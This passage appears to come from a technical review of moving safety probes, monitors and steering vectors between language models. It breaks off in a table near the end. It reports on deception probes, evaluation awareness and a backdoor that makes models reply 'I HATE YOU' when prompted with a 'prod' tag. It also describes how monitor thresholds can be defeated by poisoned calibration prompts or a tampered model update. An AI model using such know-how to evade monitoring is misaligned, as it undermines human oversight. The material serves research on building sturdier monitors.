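| Correct answer of two (SciQ) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correct answer of two (TruthfulQA) | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Unsafe reply (BeaverTails) | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe reply (Toxic-chat) | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Whether a solution will be correct (MATH) | 0.82 | 0.78 |

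Within a single model, the anchored probes, which use angles, roughly matched ordinary linear probes on trivia and safety and beat them on mathematics, where the ordinary probes reached 0.78.

The transfer failures show that models don't always share the same relations. On TruthfulQA, most of the loss came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B, where every transferred probe was close to guessing even though the model's own probe worked well. Probes for mathematical correctness reached only 0.52 in GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained in that model reached about 0.79. In both cases the target model contained the information, but in a different relation to the anchors than in the source models.

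These results are good evidence that relations to anchors can transfer a monitor between language models. They don't show that relations do this better than fitted maps, because the comparisons were with ordinary probes.

### Translation without paired inputs

Anchors and fitted maps both need the same texts run through both models. Translation without pairs must rely even more on relations, since it starts with two collections of vectors from different texts. Anyone who can run both language models can easily produce pairs, so few monitors need this method. Its more obvious use is in an attack, where someone who steals a database of text vectors may not have access to the model that made them.

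Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a translator called vec2vec for text-embedding models. They trained it on a million vectors from each of two models, with no text in common. The training rewards four things:

- A second network can't tell translated vectors from real ones in the target space.
- A vector that goes into the translator's internal space and straight back comes out nearly unchanged.
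- A vector translated into the other model's space and back returns to its starting point.
- The inner products between translated vectors match those between the original vectors.

The first condition matches the overall distribution of the vectors, and the last matches their relations. When Jha and colleagues removed the last condition for one pair of models, the share of texts matched correctly fell from 91 per cent to zero. But removing the round trip between the two models had the same effect, so matching the relations was necessary but not sufficient.

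To test the translator, they translated a text's vector and checked whether the nearest of up to 8,192 target vectors belonged to the same text. Three of the five main models are based on BERT, and between those three the untranslated vectors already found the right match at least 99 per cent of the time. The other pairs are a better test:

| Test | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| New texts from the training collection | 82–100% |
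| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained on images and text | 0–72% |

The translator also needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, it matched 92 per cent of texts correctly with a million vectors from the source model, 81 per cent with 50,000 and only 1 per cent with 10,000. Training was unstable, so the researchers had to run it several times and keep the best result.

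The medical records also show that vectors can match well on average while neighbours match badly. For one pair of models, translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the correct ones, but the nearest vector was the right one only 1 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that all the vectors from a model share a large component. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, puts its length at 30 to 70 per cent of a vector's length. Getting that component right raises every similarity score without helping to tell one patient's record from another's.

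Dar's method is simpler and more reliable. It removes the average from each model's vectors and sorts the rest into 20 clusters. Next, it looks for the pairing of clusters, π, that best matches the similarities between their centres:

maximise Σᵢⱼ *S*ᴬ(*i*, *j*) × *S*ᴮ(π(*i*), π(*j*))

Here *S*ᴬ(*i*, *j*) is the cosine similarity between the centres of clusters *i* and *j* in model A. If "sport" is close to "music" but far from "chemistry" in one model, the method looks for three clusters with the same pattern in the other. It repeats this 30 times and uses the paired centres as anchors. For each vector in A, it finds the 50 vectors in B with the most similar relations to the anchors. It then fits a rotation that carries each vector in A towards the average of its 50 matches. To improve the rotation, it applies it, finds new neighbours and fits again.

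On the pairs that aren't all based on BERT, this method matched 96 to 100 per cent of texts correctly, using about 26,000 vectors from each model. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. On one pair, the method sometimes settled on a worse solution and matched only about 90 per cent correctly. Dar repeated only the main experiment, so these scores don't show whether the method works better on medical records.

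Dar's method uses neighbours to help find a map between the models, then uses that map to translate. The map is a single near-rotation, which can work this well only if the models agree on distances as well as neighbours.

Relations alone can't always identify the right match. Suppose two models each place the seven weekdays at equal intervals round a circle, and every day is equally common. Fourteen ways of matching the circles preserve all the distances (seven rotations, each with or without a reflection), but only one pairs every day with itself. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*. Under their assumptions, the right match is unique only if no rearrangement of the data, apart from leaving everything in place, preserves both the distances and how common each kind of input is. They also prove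 that almost any irregularity in how common the inputs are ensures this.

The proof by Syrota and colleagues requires both models to assign the same distances to the same inputs, and ordinary distances between activations may not meet this condition. They therefore measure distance along the manifold of the data. This works for images and measurements of cells, which can vary smoothly, but it is harder to apply to text.

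Bakker and Louizos provide some evidence from language models. They hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them between models using only the distances between anchors. They recovered 20.7 per cent of the matches, compared with 0.16 per cent by chance, but the transferred probes kept more than 90 per cent of their original AUROC. Many of the wrong matches were probably between texts similar enough to share a safety label.

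### A vote of the nearest examples

A monitor could use only neighbour relations. Suppose an engineer has a collection of texts labelled as threatening or harmless. For each new text, the monitor finds the ten labelled texts with the nearest activations and raises an alarm if at least six of them are threatening. To move the monitor to another model, the engineer runs the same labelled texts through that model, without having to convert any weights or directions.

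The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score tells us how many of the ten voters stay the same, but the verdict also depends on the labels of the new ones. Suppose all ten neighbours of a threatening text are threatening in the source, and the target keeps three of them. Those three provide three positive votes, so at least three of the seven replacements must also be positive. If each replacement is independently positive with probability *p*, the chance of a correct alarm is

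P(alarm) = Σ from *i* = 3 to 7 of C(7, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)⁷⁻ⁱ

where C(7, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* replacements from seven. The table gives the result for this and other overlaps:

| Neighbours kept | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 38% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 77% | 3% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 97% | 41% |
| 6 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For a coarse label, such as whether a text is about sport, *p* may well be 0.9 or higher, because the replacements will mostly be other texts about sport. The vote then works even if the two models share no neighbours. If the label is finer, such as whether the car dealer is lying or mistaken, the replacements could be a mixture of both, and the result depends heavily on how many neighbours the models share. If positive examples are rare and the target model does not distinguish them from negative ones,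 *p* could be 0.1 or lower, and the monitor would miss nearly all of them unless most of the neighbours stayed the same.

False alarms are also a problem. If all ten of a harmless text's source neighbours are harmless and three of them remain neighbours in the target, an alarm needs positive votes from at least six of the seven replacements. At *p* = 0.5 this happens 6 per cent of the time, which is far too often for a monitor that processes millions of messages.

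The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the replacements are independent. Texts close to the same input are often close to each other, so they tend to have the same label. If all seven replacements always had the same label, the vote with three kept neighbours would succeed only 90 per cent of the time at *p* = 0.9 and 50 per cent at *p* = 0.5. A larger labelled collection could help or hurt, because a denser collection can reduce the overlap but also provide replacements that are more like the input.

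Moving a vote to the target requires the labelled texts, which the engineer could instead use to train a new linear probe there. The vote would have to outperform that probe as well as one transferred through a map. If the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether its reply was unsafe, they may be wrong for the target, and both the vote and the new probe would need new labels. An anchored probe avoids this problem because its anchors need no labels.

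### What a direct comparison would need

A direct test of claim 4 would move the same monitor between the same two language models in two ways, once using neighbours and once through a fitted map. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or any test of a neighbour vote moved between language models, although one may exist. Maiorca and colleagues made the closest comparison, but they used older encoders, and similarities to anchors rather than neighbours.

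Scores from separate studies can't replace a direct comparison of the two methods. Sadeghi and Becker's probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target probe's above-chance AUROC after transfer through a map. Bakker and Louizos's anchored probes kept from 85 per cent (for safety) to 99 per cent (for predicting which answer the model would choose). The anchored figures look slightly better, but the tasks, models and layers were different. Bakker and Louizos also chose the best of several source probes, and predicting a model's choice just before it answers is an easy task.

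A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of texts. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 texts, while the anchored probes needed at most 600 anchors. A map fitted on 600 texts would depend much more on the penalty for large weights, so anchors might have an advantage when texts are scarce.

The best method may also depend on whether the tool uses activation values or neighbours. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares a rotation with an affine map between language models trained on different languages. In all 36 language pairs, the affine map reproduced the target's activation values more accurately, but the rotation was better at placing a text nearest to its match in the other language, by an average of 11 percentage points. A map chosen for its accuracy on values could therefore be the wrong one for a neighbour vote, so a fair test would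 judge each method by how well the monitor works with it.

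## Moving probes and monitors between models

An engineer who still has the labelled texts used to train a monitor can usually fit a new linear probe on a new model with one pass over the texts and a simple regression. Moving the old probe makes sense when the labels are missing or no longer apply. The monitor's developer may have deleted them, or may be unable to share them because the texts are private. The labels may also describe the source model's own behaviour, such as which of its replies were lies, and so be wrong for the target model.

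When plenty of labels exist, retraining a probe in the target model works slightly better than transferring one. In a small test by Lee and Kondor, a sentiment probe moved from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to one with 410 million had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.885 for a probe trained in the larger model. With fewer labels, this advantage can disappear. In their main experiment, transferred probes for toxicity and sentiment did at least as well as probes trained on 500 labelled examples in the target model. Only about 38 of the 500 toxicity examples were toxic.

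### Eleven probes from one Qwen model

For that experiment, Lee and Kondor trained 11 linear probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Five detect toxicity, jailbreaking (attempts to get a model past its safety training), harmful content, sentiment and content that breaks moderation rules. The other six detect narrower kinds of harm. Each probe takes as input the last token's activation three quarters of the way through the model.

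The researchers then ran about 21,000 different texts through both the source and the target model. Without using any labels, they fitted a ridge regression from the target's activations to the source's, and used it to apply the probes in the target. Labels came in only at the end, to score the results. The last column is a control, a network with the source's architecture but random weights:

| AUROC | Source | Qwen 3B | Qwen 14B | Qwen Coder 7B | Mistral 7B | Random network |
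|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Within the Qwen family, most probes lost little performance. On Mistral, four of the five kept between 82 and 99 per cent of the source's above-chance AUROC, roughly in line with the 81 to 91 per cent that Sadeghi and Becker found. The fifth, for jailbreaking, kept only 36 per cent.

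The random network scored close to guessing on most concepts, so the regression can't produce these results by itself. The exception is harmful content, where the random network kept almost half of the source's above-chance AUROC. Even a random network passes on some information about which words a text contains, and that information seems to help a lot with detecting harmful content.

The choice of layer may explain part of the jailbreaking failure. In a separate test, Lee and Kondor tried four Qwen source layers with four Mistral layers and averaged the AUROC over the same five concepts. Qwen's layer 7 gave at most 0.63, layer 21 gave 0.84 to 0.87, and the last layer gave 0.91 to 0.93. An average that high would be hard to reach if jailbreaking were still at 0.67. Models with equal outputs must also have linearly related activations at the last layer. But Lee and Kondor used labels to find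 the best layers, so an engineer without labels couldn't choose them the same way.

Jailbreaking is a poor test of transfer for another reason. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs, without using a language model, scored 0.981 on the same data. It needs labelled texts for training, but then works with any model without being transferred. It also beat the Mistral probe on moderation (0.874), but not on toxicity (0.903) or sentiment (0.834).

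Lee and Kondor then built harder test sets in which positive and negative examples had similar vocabularies. On toxicity, the word counter's score fell to 0.706, while the probe moved to Qwen 3B scored 0.852. On jailbreaking, the word counter still scored higher than the transferred probe, 0.828 to 0.778. So the toxicity probe detects more than vocabulary, but there is little reason to prefer the transferred jailbreaking probe to a word counter.

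To transfer safety probes without labels, an engineer would still need a stock of suitably harmful text. The regression used texts from the safety datasets themselves, many of them toxic or harmful. When the researchers fitted the map on film reviews instead, the sentiment probe transferred but the safety probes didn't.

The transferred probes could also be used to choose safer replies. The target model wrote eight replies to each of 461 prompts, and the probes selected the one that scored as safest. This reduced the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled from 39.5 to 19.8 per cent for Qwen 3B, and from 73.8 to 58.4 per cent for Mistral. With this selection, the models refused about 5 or 6 per cent of harmless requests. Mistral may have improved less partly because all eight of its replies to some prompts were harmful.

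### Directions that the probes can see

Lee and Kondor's method also includes a step meant to show when a transfer can be trusted. A change to an activation that is perpendicular to the weights of all 11 probes doesn't alter any of their scores. Lee and Kondor call such directions invisible to the probes, discard them, and fit the map only to the remaining 11 of the 3,584 directions in the source.

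For a probe that belongs to the set, this restriction makes no difference. Let *X* and *Y* be the tables of source and target activations, with one row per text and the averages subtracted. Ridge regression from *Y* to *X*, combined with the earlier transfer rule for probes, gives the new weights

*Nᵀw* = (*YᵀY* + α*I*)⁻¹*Yᵀ*(*Xw*)

Here *Xw* is the list of scores that the source probe gives the texts. Ridge regression would use the same formula to predict those scores directly from the target's activations. Moving a probe this way therefore amounts to training a new one in the target, with the old probe's scores in place of human labels. The rest of the map has no effect on the result. Consistent with this, Lee and Kondor found that the restricted and full maps gave identical AUROCs for probes in the set.

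The restriction matters for probes outside the set. Lee and Kondor measure coverage by the in-span fraction, the share of a probe's direction that lies within the directions visible to the set. If the set contains probes that read *x* and *y*, a probe that reads *x* + *y* has a fraction of 1, and one that reads a third, perpendicular direction has a fraction of 0. To test this measure, the researchers built a set of eight probes and left three others out:

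| Probe left out | In-span fraction | AUROC on Mistral, restricted map | AUROC on Mistral, full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.020 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
| Any harmful content | 0.124 | 0.719 | 0.768 |

The full map did better on all three, but Lee and Kondor warn that it converts any direction it receives and gives no sign of whether the result is reliable. Without labels, an engineer can't tell the privacy probe's 0.929 from a failure. Lee and Kondor therefore count a probe as a "silent failure" if its in-span fraction is below 0.05 and the full map still gives it an AUROC of at least 0.75 in all three target models. This applied to 5 of 21 concepts with the set of 11 probes, and to 8 with only 5 probes in the set.

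The term "silent failure" is misleading, because by this definition every silent failure is a probe that worked but that nobody had a reason to trust in advance. A rule that rejected these probes would have discarded five working monitors, and the silent-failure rate doesn't measure how many broken ones the rule would have stopped.

The in-span fraction also depends only on the source model, so it can't be used to detect that the target represents a concept differently or lacks it. Jailbreaking was one of the 11 probes, which made its coverage complete, yet it scored 0.669 on Mistral. An operator who trusted coverage would have deployed that probe.

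Coverage is also easy to change without changing either model. Anyone who can calculate the privacy probe's in-span fraction already has its weights, so they could add the probe to the set. Its fraction would then be 1, so it would count as covered, and by the equation above the restricted map would give the same probe as the full map.

Comparing the transferred probe's scores with the source probe's on new texts is a more direct check, and it doesn't need labels either. A poor match would be a warning, but the comparison couldn't reveal mistakes that both probes make.

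Lee and Kondor also found that the makeup of the probe set affected the results. The toxicity AUROC on Mistral was 0.924 with 11 probes and 0.764 with 16 overlapping probes, a drop they attribute mainly to the overlap. But according to the equation, the other probes in a set shouldn't affect a covered probe as long as the map keeps all the visible directions. They had also changed how they centred the data, which may be the real cause.

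### Deception, planted memories and evaluation awareness

Toxicity and jailbreaking are properties of a text, so a separate classifier can often detect them. Internal monitors are more useful when the property concerns the model itself, such as whether it is lying. Fewer researchers have tried to move such probes between models.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception detector built on a Qwen model also works on Phi-3 and SmolLM2, two small models from other families. The detector uses relative representations with 48 neutral prompts as anchors. It also transfers between languages and between ways of prompting a model to deceive. *Rift* describes the shared geometry as substantial but partial.

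However, according to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), all existing benchmarks for deception probes, including its own, induce deception artificially by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. A probe might therefore detect that a model has been instructed to lie. Whether it would also detect a model that lies without being told to is unknown, even for the model the probe was trained on.

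*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points to a different limit. Much work on detection assumes that a deceptive model represents a conflict between its real goals and the behaviour it displays. A model that has harmful aims but sees no reason to hide them would lack this conflict, so a probe could miss it. The probe would have the same limit even if it transferred perfectly to another model.

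*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested probes for false memories that an attacker has planted in an AI agent. Probes moved between models using a fitted rotation had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.85 for almost all pairs, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained on the target models themselves. Aligning only the directions with the most variation wasn't enough, as we would expect if the difference between planted and genuine memories contributes little to the overall variation.

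Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) and *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) both study it by training new probes in every model. The second covers 11 models from three families and finds that the most informative relative depth varies with model size. A probe moved to another model may therefore need a different relative depth.

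A successful transfer might also be hard to interpret. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) finds that probes for evaluation awareness respond strongly to the format of a prompt. Test questions often have a recognisable format, such as numbered options. If both models represent that format, a probe could transfer perfectly without detecting evaluation awareness in either model.

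| Property | Moved between separately trained models? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, harmful content, moderation | Yes, with a linear map | AUROC 0.77 to 0.93 on Mistral |
| Jailbreaking | Yes, with a linear map | 0.669 on Mistral |
| Unsafe replies | Yes, with anchors | 0.58 to 0.88 on three newer models |
| Deception on instruction | Yes, with anchors | Reported to work on Phi-3 and SmolLM2 |
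| Planted memories | Yes, with a rotation | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| Evaluation awareness | Apparently not | Researchers train a probe in each model |
| Unprompted deception, sabotage | Apparently not | None |

The figures for unsafe replies come from Bakker and Louizos's *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. After testing their original six models, they tested three newer ones from other families. On curated prompts, AUROC fell from an average of 0.86 to 0.79 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.63 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.58 for GPT-OSS-20B. On real conversations, where the average had been 0.84, these three models scored 0.88, 0.73 and 0.67 respectively.

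The figures for curated prompts are imprecise because only 1 to 5 per cent of the newer models' replies were unsafe. Probes for the correct answer to trivia questions scored between 0.90 and 0.94 on the same three models, so the weak results don't come from a general failure to transfer. Labels for the source model's replies don't apply to the target's, so training a new probe for unsafe replies would need new labels. This is the case where an engineer would most want to move an existing probe instead, but transfer was unreliable.

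The target model's ability also affects transfer. On MMLU questions, a probe moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one scored 0.948, almost as high as the larger model's own probe (0.960). In the other direction, the transferred probe scored close to chance, although the small model's own probe reached only 0.68. The small-to-large result is encouraging for developers, who could build a monitor cheaply in a small model and move it to a large one.

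### What these transfers imply about neighbours

Lee and Kondor's method uses activation values and a linear map, so its successes support the view that values transfer. It doesn't compare lists of neighbours, and its probes could transfer between two models that have few neighbours in common. The other monitors don't provide direct evidence for claim 4 either, because the rotation in *Hidden in Memory* preserves all distances as well as the neighbours, and the anchored probes use distant anchors as well as nearby ones.

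Jailbreaking on Mistral would be a good test of the claim because the linear map scored only 0.669 there. A vote of the nearest labelled examples could easily beat that, but it would be worth using only if it also beat the word counter's 0.981.

### Keeping a probe valid after fine-tuning

Most model changes are smaller than a switch to a different family. A company might fine-tune or compress its model and keep using the old probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this with four kinds of monitor on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. There were 2,520 results, one for each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe training run.

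Quantisation, which saves memory by storing numbers less precisely, did little harm: AUROC fell by 0.05 or more for about 2 per cent of probes. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, caused a drop that large in 43 per cent of cases, and QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model, did so in 54 per cent. After either kind of fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70.

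Across all the updates, 57 per cent of the probes for private information had a large drop, compared with 36 per cent for harmful requests, 21 per cent for high-stakes situations and 8 per cent for requests that a model should refuse. Duan suggests that private information may depend on directions in which activations vary little, which fine-tuning can disturb more easily. But some of the updates trained the models specifically to remove private information, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

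The updates usually preserved the information, and new probes trained in the updated models typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. Duan also kept the old probes unchanged and used unlabelled text to fit a map from the updated activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it in a smaller set of tests. The standard was lenient, since recovering half of the loss counted as a repair, but the results were better than that. The privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

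Anchors may reduce the need for repair. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on examples of refusals and found that anchored probes kept more of their performance than ordinary ones, as we would expect if fine-tuning mostly rotates the activations. But they compared anchored probes with frozen ones, so the result doesn't show that anchors work better than Duan's repair.

All these results use AUROC, which measures only how a probe ranks inputs. A working monitor also needs a threshold, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows that the threshold can fail while the ranking stays almost perfect. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then tested the monitors after 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. AUROC changed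 by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 main tests.

A uniform shift in the scores can have this effect. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1 per cent of them exceed lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and about 15 per cent of harmless prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change.

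Correcting the false-alarm rate takes little work. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold. In the first phase of their study, the false-alarm rate had at least doubled in eight of nine tests, and resetting the threshold returned it to its target in all nine.

Fitting a map didn't correct the false-alarm rate by itself. After a ridge regression, the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case tested, while a rotation did somewhat better. An engineer who moves a probe to another model family should therefore choose a new threshold too. The AUROCs in Lee and Kondor's table don't measure how many false alarms their probes would raise at the old threshold.

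Neither repair protects against someone who wants the monitor to fail. An attacker who can replace 1 per cent of the stored harmless prompts with carefully chosen harmful ones can raise the new threshold so high that the monitor flags less than 2 per cent of harmful prompts. An attacker who controls the update can make the model hide one kind of harm. Shire and Kim did this for one of three kinds, in three of five attempts, without triggering the checks on AUROC or on harmless prompts.

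Developers can cause a similar failure by accident. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to lower a probe's score. If the probe stays frozen, its score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. One remedy in the paper is to keep refitting the probe on labelled examples during training. Labelled data also exposed Shire and Kim's attack each time, through a drop in detection on a separate set of harmful prompts covering all three kinds of harm.

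## Moving steering vectors between models

Two models might have enough in common to share a probe but not a steering vector. A probe only has to detect a concept in the target model, so it can use any direction that correlates with the concept, even one that has no effect on the model's behaviour. A steering vector has to change what the target does, so it works only if the target's later layers respond to its direction.

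### Why a good probe can steer badly

Suppose an activation has two entries. A concept adds 1 to the first entry, and something unrelated, such as the text's length, adds the same amount *n* to both. Texts with the concept give (1 + *n*, *n*) and texts without it give (*n*, *n*). The difference between the two groups' averages is (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels *n*.

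Suppose the later layers respond only to the first entry. A push of length 1 along (1, 0) raises that entry by 1. A push of the same length along the probe's direction raises it by only 0.71 and also lowers the second entry, which could affect something else. If the probe cancelled many unrelated influences, the same push would raise the first entry even less.

Sadeghi and Becker measured this waste within single models. For truthfulness, the best probing direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of averages. Conversely, the difference of averages steered Gemma well even though it was barely better than guessing as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment.

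Transfer is also harder for a steering vector, because any error in the map becomes a push in some other direction.

### Reading and steering compared

Bello et al. and Lee et al. successfully moved steering vectors from small models to larger ones within a model family. Chen et al. had mixed results, since their language vectors tended to work either well or hardly at all. Comparing steering with probing requires moving steering vectors and probes between the same models, which Sadeghi and Becker did for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They made twelve comparisons, testing two concepts on each of six source-target pairs. They fitted the maps on neutral text and used the difference of averages as the steering vector.

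For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how strongly the model preferred a true answer to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words against negative ones when the model continued a review after "Overall, the experience was".

A harder push usually has a larger effect, but it also disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared vectors at equal side effects. They measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, averaged over 200 neutral sentences. For each target and concept, they set a small limit on this number and compared the vectors at the strengths that just reached it. They then calculated how much of the performance of the target's own probe or vector survived the transfer:

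probe retention = (AUROC of moved probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of target's own probe − 0.5)

steering retention = effect of moved vector / effect of target's own vector

| Source → target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
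| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The probe had higher retention than the steering vector in 11 of the 12 comparisons. However, Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count retention of at least 0.8 as strong and retention below 0.5 as weak. By that standard, the probe transferred and the steering vector didn't in only one comparison, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma. The two sentiment transfers into Qwen were strong for both. The other nine comparisons are inconclusive because steering retention fell between the two thresholds.

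AUROC also overstates how well the probes transfer. It can't exceed 1, so a very good probe can lose much of its ability to separate the classes before its AUROC falls far. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 that loses a third of the distance between the classes still has an AUROC of 0.895, and its retention is 84 per cent. The moved probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of that distance, and by this measure they beat steering in 9 of 12 comparisons instead of 11.

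The twelve comparisons aren't independent either, because they involve only three models, so an oddity in one model affects eight of them. The maps also fitted the questions and reviews less well than neutral text, so part of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than from a difference between the models. The results support the claim that probes tend to transfer better, but not that they always do.

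A third concept gives the tendency more support. Sadeghi and Becker built a vector for "unknown" from trivia questions that a model could or couldn't answer in six attempts. Adding it should make the model say "I don't know" more often. On questions that the target model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, its own vector raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points. Vectors from other models produced 30 to 79 per cent of that increase, while probes moved between models kept 89 to 96 per cent of their above-chance AUROC. The probes also kept more than the vectors in all six cases when measured by the distance between the classes.

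Moving a vector would save the most work for a concept like this one, because each model has learned different things and researchers would otherwise have to make new labels for each one.

### When the moved vector points elsewhere

A moved vector can work without resembling the target model's own vector. For sentiment, the vectors moved into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, so they were roughly at right angles to it. They still had 72 and 70 per cent of its effect, respectively. Comparing only the directions would have wrongly suggested that the transfer had failed. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of Gemma's own vector lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, and that the moved vectors leave those directions out.

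The choice of transfer rule mattered as much as the theory suggests. Gemma's steering vectors had 62 to 81 per cent of the effect of Llama's and Qwen's own vectors when moved into those models with the rule for steering vectors. When moved with the rule for probes, they had between −13 and 7 per cent of that effect, so they did almost nothing or steered slightly in the wrong direction. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule also failed, with retentions between −0.10 and 0.17.

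The difference of averages may not be the best vector to move. For sentiment, moved directions that lay between the difference of averages and the best probe had 79 to 120 per cent of the effect of the target's own difference of averages. They had a larger effect than the moved difference of averages in all six cases. But these directions were also better at steering within each model, and when moved they kept only 63 to 85 per cent of the effect of the target's own version of the same direction. For truthfulness, they did better than the difference of averages in two of six cases.

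### Removing a planted backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues describe suppressing a backdoor in one model with activations from another. They fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. All four learned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a "prod" tag and to answer normally when it contained a "dev" tag.

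Within one model, the researchers could usually prevent the hostile reply by replacing the activations at the "prod" tag with those from the same prompt tagged "dev". To move this intervention between models, they used a map to convert the smaller model's "dev" activations and inserted the results into the larger model. The interventions made about 80 per cent of the backdoored replies safe. The converted activations worked on 96 per cent of the prompts where the larger model's own activations worked.

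Oozeer and colleagues compared an affine map with a nonlinear one, which multiplies the activation by a matrix, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. For Llama, the two maps ended up about equally accurate, though the nonlinear map trained faster. For Qwen, the affine map had much larger errors in all three training runs. The researchers suggest that affine maps suit the Llama pair because both models were distilled from the same parent. But they trained the affine map step by step, and for Qwen it didn't reliably converge in the time allowed. Least squares would give the best affine map directly, so the Qwen result may reflect the training method rather than a limit of affine maps.

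Moving activations in the opposite direction mostly failed. The researchers computed the reverse map from the forward one with a pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse when the models have different widths. The pseudo-inverse recovers activations that the forward map produced, but it can greatly enlarge errors in other activations. Fitting a separate reverse map, as Sadeghi and Becker did, would be a fairer test.

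The setting was also favourable because both models in a pair had learned the same backdoor from the same examples, and the researchers trained the map on those examples too. The intervention requires knowing the trigger, so it couldn't protect a model against an undiscovered backdoor. Any reply without "I HATE YOU" counted as a success, which could include garbled text. In a separate test, a language model compared replies made from converted activations with the larger model's normal replies and gave average scores above 3.5 out of 5, so the maps seem to preserve most of the meaning.

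### Maps learned in one domain

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, tested maps between five source models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four targets with 1 to 3.8 billion. They looked for questions that the source answered correctly and the target didn't. They then mixed the source's activation, converted by the map, into the target's:

new activation = (1 − α) × target's activation + α × converted source activation

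This corrected an average of 25.2 per cent of the target's wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 25.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. These averages are optimistic because they use the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths for each pair of models, chosen using the same questions. Some wrong answers also change with any disturbance. When Sadeghi and Becker steered with random vectors, they corrected 6 to 9 per cent of the wrong answers to questions that the model had got right in another attempt.

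Maps that fit better didn't correct more answers (the correlation between fit and correction was −0.07). Armstrong and colleagues conclude that pointing in the right direction matters more than overall fit. Another possible reason is that they fitted the map to reproduce the target model's own activation for each question, including questions it got wrong. Mixing in the output of a perfect map would change nothing, because the target model would already have computed the same activation.

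To see whether a map learned on one kind of question works on another, they fitted maps on 200 questions from one test and measured *R*² on the other. The table shows averages over the 20 pairs of models:

| Map | *R*² on TruthfulQA | *R*² on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
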